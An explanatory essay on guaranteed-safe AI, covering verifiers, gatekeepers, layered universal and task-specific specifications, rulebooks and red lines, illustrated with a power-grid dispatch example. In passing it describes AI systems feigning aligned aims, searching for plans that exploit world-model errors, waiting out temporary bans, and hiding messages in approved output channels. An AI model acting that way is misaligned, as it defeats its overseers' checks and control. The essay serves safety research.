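# Layered safety specifications for guaranteed-safe AI: universal rules, task-specific rules, human approval and narrow deployment

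## Guaranteed-safe AI and the objection that its specifications leave harms out

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The AI proposes something, such as a plan, a design or a piece of control software, rather than acting on the world directly. A separate mechanism then uses a mathematical model of the surroundings to check whether the proposal meets a formal statement of what counts as safe. The proposal takes effect only if it passes. The term comes from the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues.

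Developers today mostly check AI systems by testing them. People look for inputs that make a system misbehave, and the developer fixes the problems they find. Nobody can test every input or future situation, so a lack of known failures doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen researchers who proposed guaranteed-safe AI, compares the standard they want with the one for aircraft and nuclear plants in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She says developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

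### One plan through the gatekeeper

The architecture has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* states formally which effects or behaviours are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that an output meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The *Guaranteed-Safe AI* entry in the Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, also describes a *gatekeeper* that sits between the AI and the world and lets only provably safe actions through.

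Electricity grids are one use that Ammann considers a good fit for guaranteed-safe AI. A grid operator must keep generation equal to demand at every moment, and a dispatch plan sets how much each power station and battery will supply over the next few minutes. Suppose an AI proposes a new plan every five minutes. The world model contains the equations for how power divides among the lines, the speed at which each station can change its output, and a range for anything uncertain, such as wind. The specification might require that no line carries more than its rating, that the grid's frequency stays within a narrow band, and that the grid could survive the sudden loss of its largest station.

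Suppose a single line rated at 500 megawatts (MW) carries power from a windy coast to a city. The forecast is that the coastal wind farms will produce between 180 and 320 MW, and the coastal towns will use between 20 and 60 MW. The AI's plan runs a gas station on the coast at 150 MW. The verifier works out the worst case that the model allows, strong wind and low local demand, which would put 320 + 150 − 20 = 450 MW on the line. This is under the rating, so if the plan also meets the other requirements, the verifier issues a *proof certificate*, a record that the operator or a regulator can check without trusting the AI. The gatekeeper then sends the plan to the power stations. If the plan ran the gas station at 220 MW, the worst case would be 520 MW, so no proof would exist, the gatekeeper would not send the plan, and the operator would have to use another one.

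None of this required an exact wind forecast. The model only had to allow everything the real grid can do. Such a model is called a *sound over-approximation*, and anything proved about it also holds for the real system. In Ammann's example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 without specifying the exact temperature. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, and that the AI may well forecast better than the model. The drawback of a cautious model is that it also rules out some harmless plans. The gatekeeper would have blocked the 220 MW plan even on an evening with 200 MW of wind, when the plan would have done no harm.

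The safety check does not depend on the AI's goals. Skalse (2024) counts this as an advantage in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the announcement of the paper on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research). Nobody has to interpret the AI's internal workings, and a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims must still produce a plan that passes the check.

### What the guarantee asserts

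Definition 3.1 of the paper, in plain words, says that a GS AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier must together produce that guarantee. There may be one world model or a whole set of them, or a probability distribution over several, and the same goes for specifications. This allows for people who are unsure which model or which specification is right. For a plan π, a specification φ and a set of models, a typical guarantee reads:

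for every model *M* in the set, P(π violates φ, given *M*) ≤ ε

Here ε is an upper limit on the chance of a violation. Ammann describes guarantees of several strengths. A Boolean proof establishes a yes-or-no statement, such as that two subsystems will never run at the same time. A proof of a sound bound establishes that the chance of some event is at most, for example, 1%. A weaker guarantee shows only that an estimate will approach the correct bound as the computation runs longer, so the current estimate may still be wrong.

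All of these guarantees are conditional. If the world stays within what the model allows, the plan meets the specification with at least the stated probability. This does not guarantee that the model fits the world, that the specification includes every harm, or that things go well after the period it covers. Defenders of the approach mostly accept these limits. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay in favour of the approach, has "modulo assumptions" in its title and offers a near-term application without claiming to solve AI safety in general.

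Critics have often thought the proposal promises more than that. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes its advocates as mostly believing that proofs can guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the paper makes no such promise. A specification may itself refer to probabilities of harm, and the approach requires a bound on the probability of failure, which can be above zero. The verifier doesn't have to produce a formal proof either; it can use a procedure that computes the bound and converges at a known rate.

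Martínez Suñé is right about what the paper says. The misreading has a source in an earlier claim by two of the paper's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that no AI, however superintelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Dickson responded to the correction with a more interesting objection than the original one, arguing that for the threats people worry about most, a bound is of little use unless it is very close to zero. For example, a DNA synthesiser that makes a pathogen 1% of the time is not reassuring when someone is trying to make it do so.

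The grid example shows this. Suppose the verifier bounds the risk of a dangerous violation at one in a million per plan. A plan every five minutes makes 105,120 plans a year. If each plan carries the maximum risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 1 − (1 − ε)^n = 1 − 0.999999^105,120, or about 0.10. To hold the rate to one catastrophe per millennium, a threshold that came up in the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, the bound per plan would have to be around one in a hundred million. The proposal does not promise zero risk, but a system that makes many consequential decisions needs the risk per decision to be close to zero, and errors in the model could easily be larger than the bound.

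Most of Dickson's essay is about such errors. A *model gap* is a difference between the world model and the world that invalidates a guarantee. For example, if a gale pushes the coastal wind farms to 380 MW, outside the model's range, the approved plan can put 510 MW on the line. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified software that helped to land it, but they proved only that the program was free of certain bugs, and the proof did not cover the physics of landing. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

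Biology looks harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for twenty minutes of simulated time, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. The data needed to model a whole body do not exist either, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson doubts that AI will fill these gaps before it becomes dangerous itself. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

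Ammann has an answer to each of these, some stronger than others. On biology, Ammann again relies on over-approximation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. Such a test would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider system of biological defence around it is too hard for current capabilities. On whether AI can help, Ammann could point to success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal proofs, which had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and automated proving has improved a great deal since. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and the doubt was about models and specifications. Ammann suggests protecting the machine on the bench with cryptographic authentication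 and tamper-resistant hardware.

### Why a perfect model would not be enough

Even if the world model had no errors, the operator could still approve a harmful plan, because the specification might not mention the harm. For example, a plan might keep every power line within its rating by cutting power to a district where several people run dialysis machines at home. If the engineers had written a rule for hospitals but had not thought of home dialysis, the proof that the plan meets the specification would be valid, and someone would still die. This is a *coverage gap*, a harm that can occur even though the plan satisfies every written specification.

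Dickson touches on the problem when discussing misinformation. A real photograph can mislead badly when someone presents it out of context, so it is unclear how to define misinformation formally. A commenter on Skalse's announcement raised a sharper version of the objection, having seen no plausible case for a safety specification that is "both sufficient and achievable". Rules that protect the boundaries around people and other systems seemed achievable to the commenter but not sufficient, partly because they cannot distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence on a person's mind. A sufficient specification would have to encode much of what people care about, which the commenter expected to be about as hard as ambitious value alignment, the project of specifying human values well enough for an AI to act on them.

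The objection has force because a verifier passes any plan that satisfies the specification, even a harmful one. A capable AI searches an enormous space of plans, and if it is hostile, or merely pushes hard towards some goal, it may well choose a plan that does harm in a way no rule covers. Better proofs would not prevent this, because the proof is already correct in showing that the plan satisfies the specification. Only a better specification would help, and after each repair it may still leave out other harms.

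One natural response is to keep a whole distribution of candidate specifications and admit only plans that are acceptably safe across it. The commenter thought that this would probably produce an AI that does nothing or one that locks the world into whichever path looks least harmful. A defender of the approach agreed that an AI that does nothing was the most likely way for the scheme to fail, but thought that some valuable tasks would still be possible. For example, robots could install solar panels under rules against hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and under a rule that they talk to people only through a highly structured script. The defender granted that such tasks would not by themselves end the period of acute risk from AI. The commenter still objected that a system free to help in ways nobody had considered could also cause harm that nobody had considered.

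The objection seems right for an AI with open-ended outputs, and proponents of GS AI concede more of it than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann does not think GS AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it. The disagreement is about narrower systems. How much a specification has to cover depends on what the system's outputs can affect. A dispatch plan is a list of numbers that go to power stations, and engineers have long experience of how such numbers can hurt people. Nobody has comparable experience of everything that a paragraph of advice from a very capable AI might lead to. Narrowing the system therefore makes the problem smaller, but the dialysis case shows that even a narrow system's specification can leave harms out.

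Ammann also points out that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between what people mean by safety and what they manage to write down, and that others can at least inspect a formal specification. That is a fair reason to prefer GS AI to a less explicit method, but inspection helps the dialysis patient only if someone notices the missing rule.

The fuller reply to the coverage objection is to stop relying on one specification to cover every harm. Different people have proposed parts of this reply, but nobody has presented them together as a single scheme.

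- *Universal backstops* are safety rules for every deployment, whatever the task. Skalse's examples of what a specification can forbid would suit the role: copying itself to external computers, modifying its own source code, communicating outside certain channels.
- Ammann proposes *task-specific specifications*, which mark out the states that one particular system must not enter and make no attempt to capture human preferences as a whole.
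- Human judgment enters because Ammann wants people to be able to audit the formal models and specifications; a stricter version has a person approve each verified plan as well.
- Both the defender on the Alignment Forum and Ammann would limit deployment to narrow uses, which for Ammann means domains that science already understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.
- Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run only for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again, and Ammann describes monitors that hand control to a simpler backup controller when observations stop matching the model.

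## How universal and task-specific rules combine in one specification

An AI that runs a power grid might have to obey both universal rules, which apply to every AI, and task-specific rules, which engineers wrote for grids. The verifier needs a single statement to check, and the simplest way to write one is to require all the rules together. If G stands for the universal rules and T for the task-specific rules, the specification is G ∧ T, where ∧ means "and". A plan passes only if it satisfies every rule in both sets.

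T covers the deployment's purpose as well as its particular hazards. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British government research programme on guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple (2024) likewise asks for formal specifications of safety criteria "as well as of task success".

In a conjunction like this, adding a rule can only remove plans. The engineers who write T cannot permit something that G forbids, however careless they are. But each new rule may also remove harmless plans, and enough rules may remove all of them.

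### Reaching the goal and avoiding the forbidden states

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the combined requirement can become a *reach-avoid problem*, a standard form in control engineering. The system must reach one of a set of goal states without entering any forbidden state. T sets the goal, and both G and T forbid certain states. For example, after a power station fails, the goal might be to return the grid's frequency to normal within five minutes. T would forbid states in which a line carries more than its rating, and G might forbid states in which people lose an essential service.

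Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization*, give a precise version for systems with random disturbances. For every permitted starting state, they require:

P(the system reaches the goal within H steps, and enters no forbidden state before that) ≥ δ

Here H is the time limit and δ is the lowest acceptable probability of success. Under this definition, the system only has to avoid forbidden states until it reaches the goal. A plan could restore the frequency in the third minute, overload the coastal line in the fourth, and still count as a success. Ending the requirement at the goal may be acceptable for a robot that switches off on arrival, but a universal rule should still apply afterwards. The definition in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026)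 treats reaching and avoiding as separate properties and requires avoidance at every step up to the time limit. Even then, the system could reach the time limit in a state that makes an overload inevitable a minute later, so engineers should count a state as a goal only if the system can safely continue from it.

A single threshold δ also hides a difference that matters. If δ is 0.99, the remaining 1% could consist of occasions when the frequency recovered a little late, or of occasions when a city lost power. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to combine several limits on probabilities in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so engineers can set the two separately:

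P(the system enters a forbidden state) ≤ 0.0001, and P(the system reaches the goal) ≥ 0.99

Computing such probabilities exactly is usually intractable for systems with continuous states and nonlinear behaviour. Mazouz and colleagues instead look for a certificate, a mathematical function that provably gives a lower bound on the chance of success. A plan that succeeds 99.9% of the time might get a certificate for only 97%, and the gatekeeper would then block it. So when the verifier finds no proof, the operator doesn't know whether the plan is dangerous or the bound is too loose. Mazouz and colleagues also tested the method on systems with just one to eight state variables, while a national grid has thousands.

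Some rules compare what happens under the AI's plan with what would have happened without it, rather than describing a set of states. For example, Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the AI's controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Engineers can still add such a rule to G, but the verifier has to handle it separately from the reach-avoid problem.

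### When the rules conflict, or do nothing

Most conflicts between G and T are mild. For example, if the cheapest dispatch plan breaks a universal rule, the gatekeeper blocks it, as it should, and the AI has to find a more expensive plan that satisfies both.

A conflict is more serious when T requires something that G forbids. Suppose T limits the coastal line to 500 megawatts (MW), and on a cold evening the city needs 520 MW from it. The only way to stay within the limit is to cut off some customers, which G forbids. No plan satisfies G ∧ T, so the gatekeeper blocks every plan. The engineers then have to revise T, perhaps by letting the line run slightly hot for fifteen minutes. They can look for such conflicts before deployment. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications* includes a backward version of the problem, which is to find the starting states from which the system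 can meet the requirement. If the grid could plausibly start in a state outside this set, the rules may leave the AI with no acceptable plan.

Sometimes G alone is impossible to satisfy. If a storm disables two large power stations, the operator may have to choose between disconnecting one district now and losing the whole region a minute later. Both options break the rule about essential services, so both are equally unacceptable under the conjunction. Blocking both doesn't help, because the grid then keeps running on an old plan that no longer fits the conditions.

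The opposite failure is a T so loose that it excludes nothing, which makes G ∧ T the same as G. If an engineer requires only that total generation match total demand, and forgets the line ratings, the gatekeeper can approve a plan that melts the coastal line unless a universal rule happens to forbid it. The verifier would give no warning. A partial remedy is to check which plans, if any, are accepted by G but rejected by T. Ammann also proposes using narrow AI systems to generate counterexamples and surprising implications of a draft specification, so that its writers can see what they have allowed. If the specification omits the goal, an AI that does nothing may satisfy every rule.

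### Ranking the rules

Self-driving cars regularly face impossible choices like the storm case. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the formalism they used for such choices at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number that measures how badly the outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

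Under the rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line to avoid it. Crossing the line breaks the lane rule but satisfies the collision rule, which ranks higher, so the car crosses. Some rules can have equal rank, and others can have no ranking relative to each other, which leaves the manufacturer free to decide. Older methods are special cases of rulebooks. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that a weighted sum of penalties corresponds to giving all rules equal rank, and a strict ordering corresponds to ranking every rule above or below every other.

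The order in which rules are ranked can decide which vehicle a car hits. In one of Censi and colleagues' planning experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs nearly 13 metres to stop and cannot avoid a collision. When the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's own fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations should set such priorities after public debate, rather than engineers alone.

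Rulebooks suit a division between G and T well. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional rules added to it, and they prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses a strict preference set by the existing rules. If each deployment adds T below G, T only chooses between outcomes that G leaves open. A rule added higher up, however, can overturn existing preferences. The number of rules may also grow quickly. The production code at nuTonomy had about 15 in 2019, for a limited operating area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

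A strict order causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two dispatch plans carry a 0.000010 and a 0.000011 chance of cutting off customers, and the slightly safer plan costs a million pounds more. Under a strict order the expensive plan always wins. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, fixes this by giving each rule its own way of measuring risk, such as the average or the worst case, and its own threshold:

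score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 0.0001, both plans score zero on the rule about cutting off customers, so the choice between them can depend on the rule about cost. For a related reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, because an AI that has done so has no incentive to optimize further.

A gatekeeper can also apply thresholds to a rulebook. If it approves only plans that score zero on every safety rule and task requirement, the rulebook becomes G ∧ T again. If no plan meets this standard, the ranking still identifies the least bad one. Censi and colleagues deliberately use "no concept of infeasibility", because a moving car must always take some action.

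Ranking plans is risky as a general policy for a gatekeeper, because some plan always ranks first, so an AI that offers only harmful plans would get one of them approved. The hard conjunction seems clearly better when refusing is safe, as when a laboratory decides whether to make a new protein. Operators also need a ranking when refusing is itself dangerous, as on the grid after the storm, and they should agree on it before the emergency.

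Priorities can also depend on context. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on rulebooks, an ambulance on duty may put making progress above following the road rules and drive against the traffic. This is sensible for an ambulance, but anyone who can change how the system classifies its context can also change which rule takes priority. A universal rule should therefore keep its rank in every context. Censi and colleagues treat only the top priority, human safety, as settled and consider the others open to discussion.

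### A smaller core outside the planned scenarios

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains an example that comes close to G ∧ T in practice. A self-driving car must satisfy a full rulebook in the scenarios its designers planned for, and a smaller core specification everywhere else. If D means "the car is in a planned scenario", the requirement is:

G ∧ (if D, then T)

A self-driving car must always follow the universal core rules, but its task-specific rules apply only where the designers have a good model of the road. The task-specific rules might cover courteous lane changes, for example, while the core might require only that the car slow down, avoid people and stop somewhere safe. Outside the planned scenarios, a backup system enforces the core rules.

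Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the environment. This matters more than the short list of rules. The full model might assume that other drivers stay in their lanes, and a proof that relies on this would not apply during a street festival. A proof for the backup system that assumes only limits on how fast people and vehicles can move would still hold. Their example covers one car, and extending the idea to rules for every AI is a further step. Still, the example suggests that universal rules should be few, and that engineers should be able to prove that a system follows them using assumptions that still hold when the detailed model is wrong.

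### How ambitious each specification is

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They do not place the layers on this scale, but most would fit naturally on it.

| Level | What the specification consists of | Layer that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | The judgment of a pool of people | Human approval of plans |
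| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | None |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Simple universal rules, most rules for narrow tasks, the core that a backup controller maintains |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Rules that mention things like injury or distress |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | Large task-specific specifications |
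| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A universal rule against harm in general |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | None |

Layering is meant to avoid the need for a Level 7 specification. Restricting a system to a narrow domain also lowers the level it needs, though the table omits this because it isn't a specification. For dispatching electricity, Level 3 may be nearly enough.

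Human approval is worth including even though it sits near the bottom of the scale, because the scale ranks each kind of specification on its own. A person who can only veto plans cannot weaken the formal rules, and even an unreliable reviewer will sometimes stop a plan that the rules wrongly allow. Level 4 rules need more care than their position suggests, because a neural network that recognises distress well in ordinary situations may fail on the unusual plans that a powerful planner finds. The planner may choose those plans because the network misjudges them.

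### Adding up the risk that remains

Even a good specification leaves some risk, which has three sources. When harm occurs, the world model was either unsound or sound. If it was sound, the plan either violated the specification or met it. Every harm falls into exactly one of these cases, so:

P(harm) ≤ P(specification violated, model sound) + P(model unsound) + P(harm, specification met, model sound)

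These are the *violation risk*, the *model risk* and the *coverage risk*. The sum is an upper limit because it counts every violation and every unsound model as harmful, even though some will do no damage. The verifier's bound ε limits only the violation risk.

For illustration, a year of running the grid might have a violation risk of 0.0001, a model risk of 0.01 and a coverage risk of 0.001.

0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0111

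This is about one chance in 90. If better proofs cut the violation risk tenfold, the total would fall to 0.01101, less than 1% lower. A perfect proof would still leave 0.011. Halving the model risk would lower the total to 0.0061.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about scientific risk assessments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw.

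Ord and colleagues separate errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. They think a reasonable guess is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Formal proofs are very good at preventing calculation mistakes, since a small, trusted program can check every step, but they do much less to prevent errors in the theory or model. Ammann accepts a version of this in the 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, writing that as automated proof improves, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which are what people most need to audit.

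A model risk of 0.01 a year is already hard to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues note that small chances of model error build up over many steps, just as small chances of a violation do. With a new dispatch plan every five minutes, keeping the model risk at 0.01 requires an error rate of about one in ten million per plan. A hostile AI makes this harder because it can search for plans on which the model is wrong.

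Different layers reduce different parts of the sum:

- *Universal and task-specific rules* reduce coverage risk. Task rules deal with hazards that only specialists know about, and universal rules catch some of what the specialists forget.
- *Human approval* also mainly reduces coverage risk, since a reviewer may notice a harm that no rule mentions. A reviewer who knows the grid may spot a bad assumption in the model too.
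- *Narrow deployment* reduces both model risk and coverage risk, because there is less to model and there are fewer ways to do harm.
- *Runtime monitors and backup controllers* do not make the model sound. They reduce the chance that an unsound model leads to harm. If they stopped 19 out of every 20 such harms, model errors would contribute at most 0.0005 instead of 0.01, and the total would be 0.0016. Coverage risk would then be the largest part.
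- *Time limits* reduce all three risks per deployment, though restarting the system again and again adds them back.

Reducing coverage risk can increase model risk. The definition of GS AI requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. A rule about line ratings requires a model of the grid, while a rule against harming anyone requires a model of the people who depend on the grid, including those with dialysis machines at home. The broader rule covers more harms, but its proof relies on a model that is much more likely to be wrong. This is a reason to keep universal rules simple, even when a more ambitious rule would in theory protect more people.

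The sum holds whether or not the failures are independent, but estimates of the layers' combined effect often assume independence. If two layers each stop nine in ten of the same harms, together they let through one in a hundred only if they fail independently, and layers that share a world model may well fail together.

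## Safety rules meant to hold in every deployment

A rule for every deployment has to make sense for a power grid, a DNA laboratory and a system that writes software, although the people who write it cannot know the details of any of them. Researchers have proposed rules that forbid outcomes in the world, rules that forbid actions by the AI, and rules that limit the computers it runs on. The engineers who wrote the grid's own rules forgot about home dialysis patients, so a useful test of each proposed rule is whether it would prevent such a patient's death when a grid plan cuts off a district.

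### Forbidding catastrophe

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, a plan from 2022 that later became Safeguarded AI, starts from the view that human values are too hard to specify for now. Dalrymple's summary, *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), instead proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. AI systems close to human level would help experts write the world model and the specification. If this worked, it would allow more time to study the harder problem of human values with less risk.

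The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis*. It concerns trajectories, which are finite histories of the world's states and the AI's actions. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features of trajectories in the world model, each with a value of zero or less, such that:

- people can understand the features;
- if all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety (roughly, humanity's survival) is highly probable;
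- it is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0 using technologies within the reach of science.

One feature might be minus the number of people infected by any pathogen that the AI releases. Zero then means full compliance.

Dalrymple compares this to protecting your hearing. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that you can protect your ears without understanding music if you keep the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hopes for a similar property that is much weaker than everything humanity's considered values would endorse, but still strong enough to imply that the AI does not kill everyone. The hope is reasonable because there is a lot of room between those two standards. But the analogy makes the problem look simpler than it is, because loud sound damages the ear in a well-understood way and can be measured with a single number, while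 catastrophes can happen in many different ways.

The hypothesis is only that some list exists, so refuting it requires an argument that covers every list people could understand. The argument could be that each list permits some catastrophe, perhaps because ruling out that catastrophe requires a full account of human values. One commenter on Dalrymple's summary thought that AI-driven propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane might be such a catastrophe. The argument could also be that every list strong enough for safety requires something infeasible, such as protection from every dangerous AI that anyone else builds.

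Nobody has given a refutation of either kind, and phrases like "reasonably confident" would make one hard to recognise. A practical test is to write lists of safety rules and look for catastrophes that could happen without breaking any of them. Kolly and Segerie describe a similar search, in which language models look for extreme situations where a specification is met but people are still unhappy. If lists kept failing after many repairs, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, but it wouldn't disprove it.

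Even a successful list would allow the dialysis death, since one death is not a catastrophe in this sense. It might also allow catastrophes that come later. Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Another commenter saw a problem with both a permanent and a temporary ban on catastrophe. A permanent ban would have to account for cases such as a far future in which tiny machines have taken everything apart to build computers, which use detailed records of the old world in some complicated calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation, which nobody knows how to specify. If the ban is temporary, an unfriendly AI can wait for it to end. The commenter suggested that the system could also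 hold back other powerful AIs until human experts approved them with a cryptographic key, and Dalrymple confirmed that this was the idea. Dalrymple gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

### Boundaries around people

Dalrymple would express most of the prohibitions as rules against crossing boundaries, especially those around people. The formal tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, the outside gives you no more information about the inside:

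P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

A person's blanket is roughly the skin and the sense organs. A bullet or a virus breaks through it, so a rule against violating the blanket would cover violence and pandemics. The rule would not cover cancer, which develops inside the blanket. An AI would also have to cross the blanket to treat cancer.

The rule also does not protect the dialysis patient, because cutting off the electricity sends nothing through anyone's skin. It also cannot distinguish harmful speech from harmless speech.

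### Staying close to the world without powerful AI

Two other provisions of the Open Agency Architecture limit how much the AI changes the world. They respond to the worry that the easiest plan for a modest task might involve taking control of much else. Dalrymple already caps the score for success at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, because an AI in an uncertain world could otherwise always improve its chances by gaining power. Provision 5.1.4 adds a penalty that grows as the world diverges from the status quo, meaning the course it would take if no powerful AI did anything.

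This penalty can give the AI an incentive to interfere, which it was meant to discourage. Suppose the coastal towns in the grid example will use between 20 and 60 megawatts (MW) this evening, and the AI forecasts 40 MW. If the forecast counts as the status quo, the AI can get a perfect score by taking over people's heaters and ovens and holding demand at exactly 40 MW. If it leaves people alone, demand may differ from the forecast by up to 20 MW, which would lower its score.

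Provision 5.1.5 is meant to remove this incentive. It makes the world model deliberately agnostic about human decisions, using what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, which means uncertainty without probabilities. The model contains a set *H* of ways in which people might behave, and the AI has to prepare for the worst of them. One way to write the penalty for a plan π is:

penalty(π) = max over *h* in *H* of D(world with π and *h*, world without powerful AI and with *h*)

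Here D is the measure of divergence. The comparison is now with what people would have done, whatever that is, and the better plan changes:

| Plan | Largest divergence from the forecast | Largest divergence from what people would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Hold demand at 40 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| Leave people alone | 20 MW | 0 MW |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends similar agnosticism about how people will behave, but for another reason. A model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible to build, so it is safer to have the verifier check the plan against each of a set of possible behaviours.

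Neither the formula nor Dalrymple's summary defines D. A commenter on the summary asked how any definition could work, since everything useful that an AI does will have butterfly effects on the future, and the measure has to permit those while still penalising propaganda. Another reader replied that propaganda might not be necessary by then and that short time limits would help, but admitted that this did not directly answer the question.

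The choice of measure matters. If D compares the positions of atoms, almost any action soon produces an enormous divergence, because small disturbances to the weather grow. If D compares only totals, such as population and electricity use, an AI could cause one death and prevent another without lowering its score.

A defender of the approach later suggested instead comparing how likely outcomes are if the AI acts with how likely they would be without the AI, given that its goal happened to come about anyway. This is an improvement because achieving the goal no longer counts, and neither does a butterfly effect that leaves the odds unchanged. But someone still has to choose which variables to compare. The comparison is also strange for ambitious goals, because a world in which everybody got clean water within a month without powerful AI would probably be unusual in other ways too.

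With a good definition, this rule would cover many harms, including the dialysis death if D tracked individuals. It would also cover an AI takeover, even by a method nobody had thought of, which is its main advantage over a list of forbidden outcomes. However, it treats the status quo as acceptable, so if a pandemic is already on its way, an AI diverges least by letting it happen.

### Red lines for behaviour

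All of the rules so far concern effects on the world, so the verifier needs a large world model to check them. Rules about the AI's own actions can need much less. Skalse's examples, such as a ban on self-copying or on communicating outside certain channels, have a simple form. If F is the set of forbidden actions, then:

for every step *t*, the action at step *t* is not in F

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls such limits *red lines*. According to China Daily (2025), he wants them because general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily define "safe", but people can write down some things they definitely do not want.

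In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell asked the US Senate to require proofs that AI systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, divulge classified information or defame real people. Any system that did any of these things would have to come off the market immediately. For open-source systems, this would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and include code that lets a regulator terminate it. Russell called these requirements "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety".

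Some red lines are much easier to formalise than others. Russell and eight colleagues discussed nine candidates in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They wrote that a red line should ideally be clearly defined, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but conceded that several of their candidates fall short. Whether advice helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what that person already knows and intends, and the law on defamation and discrimination differs between countries. A verifier cannot check such a rule until someone replaces it with a narrower one.

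Even a rule against self-copying can be hard to verify. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists, would forbid an AI to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, including by creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Software can detect someone copying a file of model weights, but it is much harder to prove that a plan for training a new model will not produce a system of similar ability.

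A rule about communication channels has a different weakness, because an approved channel can carry a hidden message. If a dispatch plan gives each of 200 power stations a 16-bit number, each plan contains 400 bytes. With a new plan every five minutes, the AI sends about 42 megabytes a year, which is enough for a large computer program even if most of the digits have to be genuine. Dalrymple would limit the complexity of plans for this reason.

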